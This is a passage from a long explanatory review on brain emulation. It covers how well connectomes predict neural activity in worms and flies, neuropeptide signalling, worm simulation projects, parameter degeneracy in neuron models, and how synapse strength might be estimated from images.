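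Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But the team measured large responses in some pairs for which the model predicted almost none.

One possible reason is that the model had the right connections but the wrong strengths or signs. For example, the neuron AFD releases glutamate, which should inhibit its partner AIY, but AFD also releases a neuropeptide that makes the overall effect excitatory. The researchers therefore let the strengths and signs vary to fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

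The other possibility is that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons store neuropeptides and transmitters such as dopamine in dense-core vesicles, small packets that can release their contents away from a synapse. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein involved in this release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomical model better, though still poorly. This improvement would have no obvious explanation if the wiring diagram were complete and only its weights were wrong.

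The neuron RID is a clear case. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes.

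A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others. It is possible that no peptide carried them and that the mutation instead silenced some of the synapses along the way. Randi and colleagues could not rule this out, but they consider it less likely. In 85% of the 53 pairs, the second neuron still responded to at least one other neuron in the mutants, so it had not become unresponsive.

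Several features of the experiment could make the wiring look less informative than it is. The researchers immobilised the worms, and the added genes had made them sluggish (ordinary worms crawl at least five times as fast). Calcium in a neuron's nucleus rises and falls slowly, which blurs fast signals, and it probably reveals inhibition only in neurons that are already active. The strict threshold leaves weak or unreliable connections out of the 1,310, although it doesn't affect the R², which covers all the measured pairs. The anatomical model relies on assumed time constants and other borrowed values, and errors in these would lower the R² even if the wiring diagram were complete. But some of the disagreement between the wiring and the measured responses doesn't depend on the model, such as the responses to RID and the many directly wired pairs that tested as having no functional connection.

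Later work by the same laboratory supports a larger role for the wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the atlas and used it to predict the rest. The model could send signals only along connections in the connectome, yet it predicted responses between neurons that share no synapse. It did poorly when the team scrambled the connectome or removed the constraint. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires", though Creamer adds that extrasynaptic signals may be very important for particular connections.

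This result is compatible with the earlier one. The 2023 model had to derive responses from anatomy and borrowed values, and even the refitted version could change only weights and signs, whereas Creamer's model learned from measured responses. As in the fly's visual system, the wiring diagram became much more useful once training supplied the information it leaves out. But a model that reproduces a response through the wiring doesn't prove that the worm sends the signal that way, because a long chain of synapses with adjustable strengths can imitate a signal that travels by diffusion.

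### A map of the peptide signals

Neurons make neuropeptides by cutting them from longer proteins. After release, a peptide can diffuse for micrometres and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm has at least 159 genes for the longer proteins, which yield more than 300 peptides, and about 150 genes for known or predicted receptors. The human genome has similar numbers of these genes.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of these signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They began with a laboratory screen that had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, and kept the 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes whose products reacted at low concentrations. They then used gene-expression data to identify which neurons make each peptide and receptor. They drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide,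 the second makes its receptor, and the two are close enough for the peptide to reach.

How far peptides travel is uncertain, so the team compared several assumptions. The strictest was that a peptide reaches only neurons touching the one that released it. They rejected this because it would leave many receptors with no source of peptide. For example, only the ASG neurons make the peptide CAPA-1, and their axons lie in one of the four layers of the nerve ring, the main bundle of fibres in the head. But neurons in all four layers have the receptor for it.

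If peptides act only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, they form 34% of all possible connections between neurons. If they can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, such as the head, they form 44%. Chemical synapses form 2.5%. Only about 5% of the shorter-range peptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but in the peptide map they are connected to much of the nervous system.

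Dopamine, serotonin and two related transmitters, together called monoamines, form another such network. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) found that 18 neurons release monoamines and that 96% of the resulting connections do not appear in the wiring diagram. Tyramine, a typical case, is released by only two neurons. Of the 114 neurons with receptors for it, just 7 receive a synapse from either of those two.

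These maps show which signals are possible. A neuron may make a peptide but release it only under certain conditions, and a receptor may respond too weakly to matter. In their atlas of actual responses, Randi and colleagues found functional connections in only 6% of neuron pairs, including connections that run through synapses. The atlas shows fewer connections than the maps partly because its threshold was strict, and partly because many peptides and monoamines change how a neuron responds to other inputs without activating it themselves.

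### One circuit, several behaviours

A neuromodulator can open or close ion channels in a neuron, making it easier or harder to activate, or change how much transmitter its synapses release. A modeller can represent the effect on synapses by adding a factor, m, to the weight formula from the fly model of Shiu and colleagues:

w_ij(t) = s_j × A_ij × k × m_ij(t)

The constant k replaces 0.275 mV, and m_ij(t) depends on which modulators are present at time t. The fly model in effect fixes m at 1 at every synapse.

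Suppose a sensory neuron makes ten excitatory synapses onto a neuron that drives forward crawling and ten onto another that drives backward crawling. If a modulator doubles the strength of the first set of synapses and halves the strength of the second, the same sensory signal affects forward crawling four times as strongly as backward crawling. A different modulator could reverse the preference. The synapse counts in the connectome would be the same in both cases. Physiologists have found real examples of such switching in the circuit that controls a crab's stomach.

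Worms also change how they respond to the same surroundings. On food they alternate between roaming, moving fast and turning rarely, and dwelling, moving slowly and turning often. Bentley and colleagues note that monoamines signal conditions that matter to the whole animal, such as whether food is available, and link sensory neurons directly to motor neurons. A model without modulators can at best reproduce one such state at a time.

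Modulation may also explain some of the variability in the atlas. Activating the same neuron sometimes produced a response in a second neuron and sometimes did not, and the sign of the response occasionally changed. Recent activity and differences between individual worms probably contribute too.

The worm may be an extreme case. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by diffusion suits a very small animal and may be slower, weaker or more local in a larger brain. But mammals also use neuropeptides widely, including in the cortex, so the worm results are a reason to measure these signals in other species. They don't show how large the effect will be in those species.

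### Attempts to build a worm

OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration that began in 2011, aims to show how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes software that combines simulated neurons with a soft body moving through fluid. The project can model the worm's nervous system at several levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire neurons to cells with many compartments and ion channels. It needs this flexibility because, according to *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018), nobody had determined how much detail a model needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour.

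The simulated worm can crawl. But researchers had measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers had to infer many values from other species. As of 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated neurons received no feedback about the body's movement. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still future goals.

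Nemaload, an academic project that ran from 2011 to 2013, planned to use optogenetics, then still new in worms. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the project's lack of success mainly to timing. Researchers had only begun to record from large numbers of worm neurons, and they struggled to keep track of individual cells as the animal bent and moved.

Zhao and colleagues released the most complete recent model, BAAIWorm, in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulation runs in a closed loop, so what the body senses affects the neurons and the neurons move the body. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed the neurons' fibres or their connections, the worm moved forward less well.

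BAAIWorm covers about 45% of the worm's neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% for a minimal emulation. Zhao's team compared five of the model's neurons with electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They optimised the properties of the synapses so that the correlations between neurons' activity would match those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many different sets of these properties could match the correlations equally well. Realistic movement doesn't show which set is right, since in one demonstration a simulated fly body learned to walk with a worm's connectome as its brain.

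Modellers in 2025 and 2026 mostly worked on parts of the problem. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* models crawling with a body of 13 rigid rods and 12 pairs of muscles. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on the neurons involved in switching between forward and backward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* covers all the neurons outside the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, but gives each a single graded voltage. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves a small network onto a chip designed to simulate neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation up to 2025 included neuropeptides.

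### Why progress has been slow

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, blame a lack of suitable measurements. They praise OpenWorm's modelling but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". Modellers cannot work out how neurons affect each other from behaviour, or even from recordings of ongoing activity, because many different sets of neuronal properties produce the same result. They need experiments that perturb neurons, and the tools for these are recent. Biologists first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, in 2021 they published the colour map that identifies each neuron, and only in 2023 did they have a strain in which they could activate and record every neuron.

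Ordinary recordings are scarce as well. One of the largest sets, published in 2023, covers about 60 freely moving worms, with roughly 150 head neurons recorded in each for 16 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no large dataset that covers 90% of the worm's neurons. They also describe a study in which Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity about 14 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms if accuracy kept improving at the same rate. That estimate applies to networks that learn from passive recordings alone, so a model that starts from the connectome might need fewer worms.

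Another explanation is that too few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Most research on neural circuits uses mice, and worm laboratories usually receive grants for narrower questions. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who long led OpenWorm, called for a dedicated institute to bring the necessary specialists together. The shortage of people and funding explains little of the delay before the tools existed, because more money could not have produced an optogenetic atlas in 1995. It better explains the delay since then, when the missing measurements have been feasible but expensive and dull to collect.

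A third view is that the worm's neurons are harder to model than a fly's. A model of simple spiking neurons with one free parameter predicted much of how the fly's feeding circuit works, but no comparable model has worked across the worm's nervous system. Most worm neurons use graded signals, some process different signals in different parts of the same cell, and peptides carry signals between a large share of them. Many types consist of only a left and a right neuron, so a model's errors in single cells have little chance to average out.

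Graded signals cannot be the whole problem, because Lappalainen and colleagues successfully modelled graded neurons in the fly's visual system. Haspel and colleagues count the worm's slow electrical signals as an advantage, since researchers can record them with slower equipment. The comparison between the species is also uneven, because Shiu's team mostly asked whether particular neurons would affect a known behaviour, whereas Randi's team asked how strongly each neuron in the head would respond to each of the others. Nobody has measured those responses across a whole fly brain, and the fly model might predict them badly too. The case for missing measurements is therefore the strongest of the three, although the worm's reliance on peptides adds to what researchers must measure.

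Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the data by perturbing every neuron in the worm. They want to learn each neuron's input-output function, a rule for calculating its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it, whether through synapses or diffusing chemicals. A model would combine these rules with a simulated body and surroundings, and should then respond to new stimuli, and to the loss or activation of neurons, as real worms do. The proposal leaves out learning and other behaviour that takes longer than a few minutes.

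The plan relies on automation. Fluid channels would carry paralysed worms under a microscope ten at a time, and one setup could process about 50,000 a year. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein, so a flash of light would activate about two random neurons in a typical worm. A given neuron would be the only one activated in about 45 worms a year, which is enough to measure its average effect on the other neurons. A given pair of neurons would be active together in only about two worms a year, and a given set of three in one worm every 67 years. Researchers would need many setups or would have to assume that the effects of larger combinations follow from those of smaller ones.

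Pooling so many worms also assumes that they are similar enough to share one model. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay supporting a similar programme, argues that existing datasets are too small and hard to combine because they come from different worms. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, it recommends collecting all the data from the same animals. To test the resulting model, researchers could delete an ion channel from it, delete the gene for that channel from living worms, and check whether the model and the worms change in the same way.

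## How neurons behave: one wiring diagram, many possible dynamics

The input-output functions that Haspel and colleagues want to measure depend largely on which kinds of ion channels each neuron has, how many of each, and where they sit in the membrane. A connectome contains none of this information, so modellers have to measure the channels' effects separately, infer them from recordings, or guess.

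### The equations of a spike

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce spikes in the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre wide enough to take an electrode. Neuroscientists still use equations of this form in their detailed models. The equations treat the membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current from synapses or an electrode. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels, and "leak" channels that stay open. Each g is a maximal conductance, which measures how easily ions would flow if every channel of that kind were open, so it depends on how many of those channels the neuron has. Each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current reverses direction.

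The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates in the channels. In the model, a sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open, which gives the factor m³h. A potassium channel needs four open n gates. Each variable follows an equation like this one:

dm/dt = α_m(V) (1 − m) − β_m(V) m

Here α_m is the rate at which closed m gates open, and β_m is the rate at which open ones close. Both depend on the voltage V. When an input raises V, the m gates open quickly, and the sodium that flows in raises V further. The h gates close more slowly, stopping the sodium current, and the n gates also open slowly, letting potassium out. Both changes bring V back down.

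Even this model needs about 22 numbers: the capacitance, three conductances, three reversal voltages, and about 15 constants in the six functions α and β. These constants describe how a channel protein works, so researchers can measure them once and reuse them wherever the same protein occurs. They cannot reuse the conductances this way, because the number of channels varies from neuron to neuron.

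Most neurons have more kinds of channel than the squid axon. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) uses a model of a crab circuit with three cells and seven synapses. Each cell has nine currents: one sodium, two calcium and three potassium currents, a leak, a current that switches on when the voltage falls, and a current that neuromodulators control. The model therefore needs 27 maximal conductances and seven synaptic strengths. A perfect electron-microscope map would show the seven synapses and give some indication of their strength, but it would show none of the 27 conductances.

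That model ignores the shape of the cells. In a neuron with long dendrites, each branch can have its own mix of channels, and an artificial neural network needs several layers to imitate how the branches process signals. *Jaxley* (2025), a paper on software for fitting detailed models, describes a network with 64 realistically shaped neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers fitted a sodium, a potassium and a leak conductance for every branch, about 55,000 values in all. The network's other 794 neurons were simple and had few branches, so each realistic neuron needed roughly 800 values.

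The software found these values by training the network to recognise handwritten digits. Computers can therefore fit very large numbers of conductances if the researcher has a target to fit them to. But success at recognising digits doesn't mean that the values resemble those in the original neurons. An emulation of a hippocampus would need a target with more information about how its neurons behave.

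### Different parameters, the same rhythm

An emulation might not need the exact values. Much of the evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts of spikes in turn. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Very different combinations could produce almost identical activity.

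Model circuits can produce similar activity with widely different parameters. A 2026 paper, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, searched for simplified circuits whose neurons burst in the usual order and with timing close to that of living crabs. Among the circuits it found, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2026) inferred sets of conductances that could account for a neuron's spikes. The conductances often differed several-fold between sets, which is consistent with measurements from identified living neurons.

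Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the existence of widely separated parameter values that give equivalent activity. Researchers choose what counts as equivalent. Two neurons may be equivalent in how often they fire but not in the exact times of their spikes.

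Degeneracy helps modellers build an emulation because they need only one workable combination of values. But the values have to work together. Suppose that a neuron keeps its rhythm only if the product of two of its conductances is 4. One cell could have values of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Averaging each conductance across the two cells gives 2.5 and 2.5, which don't work because their product is 6.25. A modeller who measured each conductance in many cells and used the averages could therefore end up with a neuron unlike any of them.

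Combinations that agree in one test can also disagree in another. *Tensor formalism for predicting synaptic connections with ensemble modeling or optimization* (Biswas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with synaptic weights. A neuron receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be negative because they measure activity relative to a baseline. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose an experimenter observes an output of 1 for the inputs (−0.5, 0.5) and an output of 0 for (0.8, 0.6). The weights (−1, 1) fit both observations, and so do (−2, 0), in which the second synapse doesn't exist. But if the next input is (0, 1), the first pair gives an output of 1 and the second gives 0.

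An emulation has to respond correctly to conditions that nobody tested while building it, so matching the original data may not be enough. *Rhythmic circuit function* generated 100 crab circuits with different parameters but similar rhythms, then changed the parameters to see when the rhythm broke down. The circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their ion channels. One reason may be that the rhythm starts in pacemaker cells, which burst because of their own channels. The result may not hold for circuits without pacemakers, but it shows that properties missing from a connectome can matter more than the strengths of its connections.

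A model can match a circuit's output and still have large internal errors. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) modelled the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories apart. Four of the model networks separated patterns about equally well and had similar activity in the main cell type, although their synaptic weights were very different. In one of them, mossy cells, another cell type, never fired.

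### The same wiring, different activity

The same wiring can lead to many kinds of activity. This is a problem for emulation, because a modeller who starts from a connectome has the wiring and needs to work out the activity. People often confuse this problem with degeneracy, which means that many sets of parameters lead to the same activity.

Two neurons are enough to show it. Suppose that A and B inhibit each other equally and that each receives a steady input of 10 units. Writing A and B for their firing rates as well,

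T dA/dt = −A + g × max(0, 10 − B)

T dB/dt = −B + g × max(0, 10 − A)

T is the time constant. The gain, g, is how much a neuron's firing rate rises for each unit of net input. It depends on the neuron's ion channels, so a connectome doesn't include it. The table gives the firing rates that the two neurons settle at.

| Gain | Start at A = 6, B = 4 | Start at A = 4, B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A = 3.3, B = 3.3 | A = 3.3, B = 3.3 |
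| 1 | A = 6, B = 4 | A = 4, B = 6 |
| 2 | A = 20, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 20 |

With a gain of 0.5, the circuit forgets which neuron was ahead. With a gain of 2, it makes a choice, since the neuron with the head start silences the other. With a gain of 1, it remembers the exact difference between them. Subtracting one equation from the other shows why. As long as both rates stay below 10, the difference D = A − B follows

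T dD/dt = (g − 1) D

so it shrinks if g is less than 1, grows if g is more than 1, and stays the same only if g is exactly 1. If T is 20 milliseconds and g is 0.99, the difference falls by 63% in two seconds. A 1% error in the gain therefore turns a permanent memory into a very short one.

Neurons with other channels can produce more kinds of activity. If the gain is high and each neuron also has a current that builds up while it is silent, the silenced neuron eventually starts to fire and silences the other, and the two take turns. Physiologists call this a half-centre oscillator. The connectome would show the same two neurons and two inhibitory connections in every case.

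Fyon and colleagues used this principle to simulate larger circuits that control four-legged movement. Each leg has one motor neuron. Four other neurons inhibit these motor neurons, some in a pattern that favours a gallop and the others in a pattern that favours a trot. When the gallop neurons fire in bursts and the trot neurons fire steadily, the front legs move together and so do the hind legs. When the two groups swap firing patterns, diagonally opposite legs move together. The researchers switched between the gaits without changing any connections, by simulating neuromodulators that change the neurons' conductances. The switch from gallop to trot worked in 200 versions of the network, whose conductances varied up to fivefold.

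The simulated modulation worked only because it depended on each neuron's state. A fixed change in conductance can affect two neurons differently even if they previously behaved alike, because their channels differ. Degeneracy therefore gives a modeller less room for error when modulators are present. However, the controller didn't need to set every conductance to a particular value, because it combined them into three numbers. These describe feedback on fast, slow and very slow time scales, and they predict whether a neuron will burst, fire steadily or stay silent. An emulation might likewise need only a few combined quantities per neuron, though nobody has shown this for a real brain. The wiring still limited which gaits were possible. Fyon and colleagues proved that the gallop cannot occur if only one neuron controls each gait instead of two.

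The values researchers assume for unmeasured properties can also change their conclusions about real wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) modelled the fly's mushroom body using synapse counts from FlyWire and 200 combinations of seven unmeasured parameters. It compared the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons with shuffled ones on a memory task. The real wiring was 9 percentage points more accurate when each version used its best parameters, but 9 points less accurate when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with measurements from flies.

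The outcome depended mainly on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to a certain subtype. Imaging implies a share of about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Flies do learn odours, so Liu concludes that the model is inadequate, not the wiring. Other findings held whatever parameters Liu chose, including that learning improves when reward and punishment use separate dopamine neurons.

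Liu's results are a reason for caution about comparisons between fly models with real and shuffled wiring. Researchers often tune a model on the real wiring and keep the same parameters after shuffling the connections, which can put the shuffled version at a disadvantage. Shiu and colleagues did this when they tested whether sugar neurons would activate the feeding neuron MN9. Their tests on living flies don't have this weakness.

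### The fly's compass

A fly keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons near the centre of its brain. A bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, and persists in darkness. This kind of circuit, called a ring attractor, has to hold the bump equally well at every position, so in theory it needs finely tuned parameters, just as the two-neuron circuit needs a gain of exactly 1 to remember a difference.

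The compass is therefore a demanding test of how much a connectome determines. Its wiring is less symmetrical than a textbook ring, and the connectome leaves out the neurons' thresholds and time constants and the synapses' gains. Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, estimated these values for each cell type instead of each neuron. With these estimates, the network held its bump and updated it correctly for a range of turning speeds. As with Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system, the researchers already knew what the circuit does.

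The parameters of Shiu and colleagues worked less well on a second fly's map, and models of the compass tolerate such a change even less. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained 40 networks to hold a heading, using the compass wiring of four flies. Of these, 36 succeeded, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 time steps. Scaling all the weights up or down by 1% in a sample of the networks raised the errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. When the researchers moved a network's parameters to a different fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

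Yad and Nabila also tried to repair the transplanted networks. They trained new ones with added noise, which made them less precise but more tolerant of changes, and then refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type, on the new wiring. This worked when the new wiring came from the same fly and differed only in which weak connections the software had filtered out: the median error fell from 45 to 8 degrees. On another fly's wiring, it fell only from 88 to 57 degrees. Maps of different flies differ partly because the flies' wiring differs and partly because laboratories reconstruct it differently, so the result doesn't show how much two flies' parameters differ.

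Living flies probably don't keep their parameters within 1% of a perfect value. Yad and Nabila found in imaging data that the fly's bump drifts gradually in darkness, which suggests the real compass is less exact than the trained networks. The real compass may also correct its gain in ways the models don't.

### How many neurons researchers would have to record

Training a network on a known task doesn't always give it the right activity, as Lappalainen and colleagues found with one subtype of motion detector. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks that start from different random values and learn the same task can reach qualitatively different solutions, only some of which produce activity resembling recordings from animals. Recordings can help researchers choose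 between the solutions, but researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a large brain.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how far a few recordings can go. They start with an artificial network, the "teacher", which stands in for a brain with a known connectome. A second network, the "student", has the teacher's wiring but doesn't have the properties of its individual neurons. A simple network of this kind might follow

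T dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j w_ij φ(a_j x_j + b_j)

where x_i is the activity of neuron i, w_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j, and φ is a curve that converts a neuron's activity into its output. The student is given the weights but must find the gain a_j and the bias b_j, which shifts the neuron's threshold. For 1,000 neurons, that leaves 2,000 unknown numbers. Without the wiring, there could be a million unknown weights as well.

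Beiran and Litwin-Kumar next chose some of the teacher's neurons to "record" and adjusted the student's parameters until it reproduced those neurons' activity. They then compared the two networks' remaining neurons, which they had not used in the fitting. They did this with several teachers, including two based on real connectomes, one from the movement circuits of a fly larva and the other from the circuit an adult fly uses to track its heading.

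With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the others well above chance. Its predictions failed when it didn't have the teacher's wiring. The two-neuron circuit shows why the wiring helps so much. If A starts at 6 and B at 4, A settles at 3.3, 6 or 20, depending on the gain. A recording of A therefore identifies which of the three gains is correct, but working out B's activity also requires knowing how A and B are connected.

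The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. Suppose that the activity of 1,000 neurons is always some mixture of three patterns. Recording three suitably different neurons is then enough to work out the strength of each pattern at any moment, provided that each pattern's contribution to those neurons is known. Adding another 1,000 neurons that follow the same three patterns would not require more recordings. The theory also gives an estimate of which neurons are most informative to record.

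The compass is a favourable case because the bump's position traces out a ring that fits mostly into two dimensions, even though Yad and Nabila's versions of the circuit have more than 400 neurons. Activity across a whole brain may involve different patterns when an animal feeds than when it flees. Researchers would have to record the brain in enough situations to see all the patterns that the emulation should reproduce. Nobody knows how many dimensions those patterns would span in a mouse or a human.

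The theory also assumes more than a connectome provides. It gives the student the teacher's exact weights, but a modeller has synapse counts. It also assumes that the student's equations have the same form as the teacher's, but a real neuron may have dendrites or slow channels that no setting of a gain and a bias can reproduce. Signals outside the synapses, changing levels of neuromodulators and learning would also make the brain differ from the model. In other teacher-student experiments, a student trained on only part of the teacher's activity could end up with a different mechanism, even though both had the same architecture. "Well above chance" is also a modest standard for an emulation. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar have shown that unknown neuron properties need not make prediction hopeless, but their tests used artificial teachers, so they don't show how accurate the predictions would be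 for a living brain.

An electrode inside a neuron gives much more information than calcium imaging because it measures voltage directly. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents in a small neural circuit* (Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model could learn from such measurements. The researchers connected two neurons from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion through a computer, which measured each neuron's voltage and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have supplied. The computer also injected a current of the kind that switches on when a neuron is inhibited. The pair became a half-centre oscillator, and the researchers knew its true synaptic currents because the computer had produced them.

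The model keeps the balance of currents from the Hodgkin-Huxley equation but replaces all the channel terms with one learned function:

C (V_t+1 − V_t) / δ = u_t − h(V_t, x_t)

V_t contains the two voltages at time t, δ is the length of a time step, and u_t is a noisy current that the researchers injected to make the neurons show a wider range of behaviour. The function h is a small artificial neural network that calculates the total membrane current, and x_t summarises the recent history of the voltages. Burghi and colleagues trained the model only on the voltages and the injected currents. It predicted both the voltages and the synaptic currents, and was more accurate when they built in more of the known biophysics.

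The model learned how the neurons responded and how they affected each other without anyone measuring their ion channels. It also trained quickly enough to be used during an experiment. But the method needs an electrode in every neuron it models, which rules it out for a whole brain. It could be more useful for measuring a sample of each cell type, if neurons of the same type are similar enough for the results to apply to all of them.

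### Predicting a neuron's behaviour from its molecules

For large brains, researchers would like to read the missing parameters from preserved tissue. They can often recognise a neuron's type from its shape and connections, and they can measure which genes it uses. If either determined how the neuron behaves, nobody would have to record its activity.

Assuming that neurons of the same type share parameters reduces the number of unknowns. If each of the male fly's 166,700 neurons needed its own nine conductances, as in the crab model, a modeller would have to find 1.5 million values. With one set of nine for each of the fly's 11,710 cell types, the number would fall to about 105,000. The reduction should be greater in a mammal, because many mammalian cell types have far more neurons than a typical fly type.

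Lappalainen and colleagues' visual-system model and Duan and colleagues' compass model both succeeded with neurons of the same type sharing parameters, and Shiu and colleagues made useful predictions about feeding with a single set of parameters for the whole brain. But a 2026 review, *Connectomes*, argues that models with such simple neurons can predict only the activity of populations, not of single cells. That seems too strict for the fly's feeding circuit, although Shiu's team tested whether particular cells had an effect, not exactly how they fired.

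The several-fold variation in identified neurons shows that a cell's type doesn't determine its conductances. Type may still determine the cell's usual activity, since degeneracy allows neurons with different channels to behave alike. In that case a modeller could give every cell of a type the same workable set of conductances, preferably one fitted to a single recorded cell to avoid the problem with averages. An emulation built this way might behave normally under ordinary conditions but incorrectly in the presence of a modulator, because cells that usually behave alike can respond to it differently. Using shared conductances would also work better for emulating a typical brain than a particular one.

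Gene expression could provide more detail than a type label. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) combined electron microscopy of the fly's compass with measurements of RNA, the working copies of genes, in its cell types. RNA shows which kinds of channel and receptor a cell can make, and so which terms belong in its equations. The size of each term is harder to obtain because it depends on how many finished channels reach the membrane, which branches they end up on, and chemical changes such as phosphorylation. RNA indicates these only indirectly.

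To estimate conductances from RNA levels, researchers need cells in which they have measured both. Patch-seq provides these data by recording a neuron's electrical behaviour and then collecting its RNA. A model trained on enough of these cells could estimate parameters for unrecorded neurons, if the relationship between RNA levels and conductances holds across cell types and brain regions. The estimates would still need checking against activity in the intact brain, because small errors in many neurons can add up to a large error in a circuit like the compass.

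Molecular data and recordings would therefore work best together. Cell types and gene expression could narrow the plausible range of each neuron's parameters, and recordings from neurons chosen using Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory could remove much of the remaining uncertainty. This is conceivable for a mouse, though it would be a very large project. In humans, doctors can place electrodes in only a few small areas of the brain and only for medical reasons, so nearly all of the parameters would have to be inferred from molecular data and cell types.

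## How strong each synapse is, and how much it varies

A connectome shows each synapse and its size, but contains almost no information about a neuron's ion channels. Shiu's and Lappalainen's teams multiplied synapse counts by a constant to get connection weights. This works only if a connection's strength correlates closely with something visible in the images.

A neuron packs its transmitter into vesicles, small packets with roughly equal contents. A synapse has one or more release sites, where a vesicle can fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. When a spike arrives, each site either releases a vesicle or does nothing, more or less at random. The average strength of the synapse is

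strength = n × p × q

where n is the number of release sites, p is the probability that a site releases a vesicle, and q is the voltage change that one vesicle causes in the receiving neuron.

Suppose a synapse has three release sites, each with a release probability of 0.4, and each vesicle changes the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.2 mV. A spike then changes the voltage by 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 mV, depending on how many sites release a vesicle. The average change is 3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24 mV, and 22% of spikes (0.6³) have no effect.

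### Estimating strength from images

In the mammalian cortex, most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs that stick out from dendrites. Electron microscopes show the spine's volume, the area of contact, and the vesicles docked at the membrane. They don't show the release probability, which is hard to measure directly at a single synapse (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010, *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses*).

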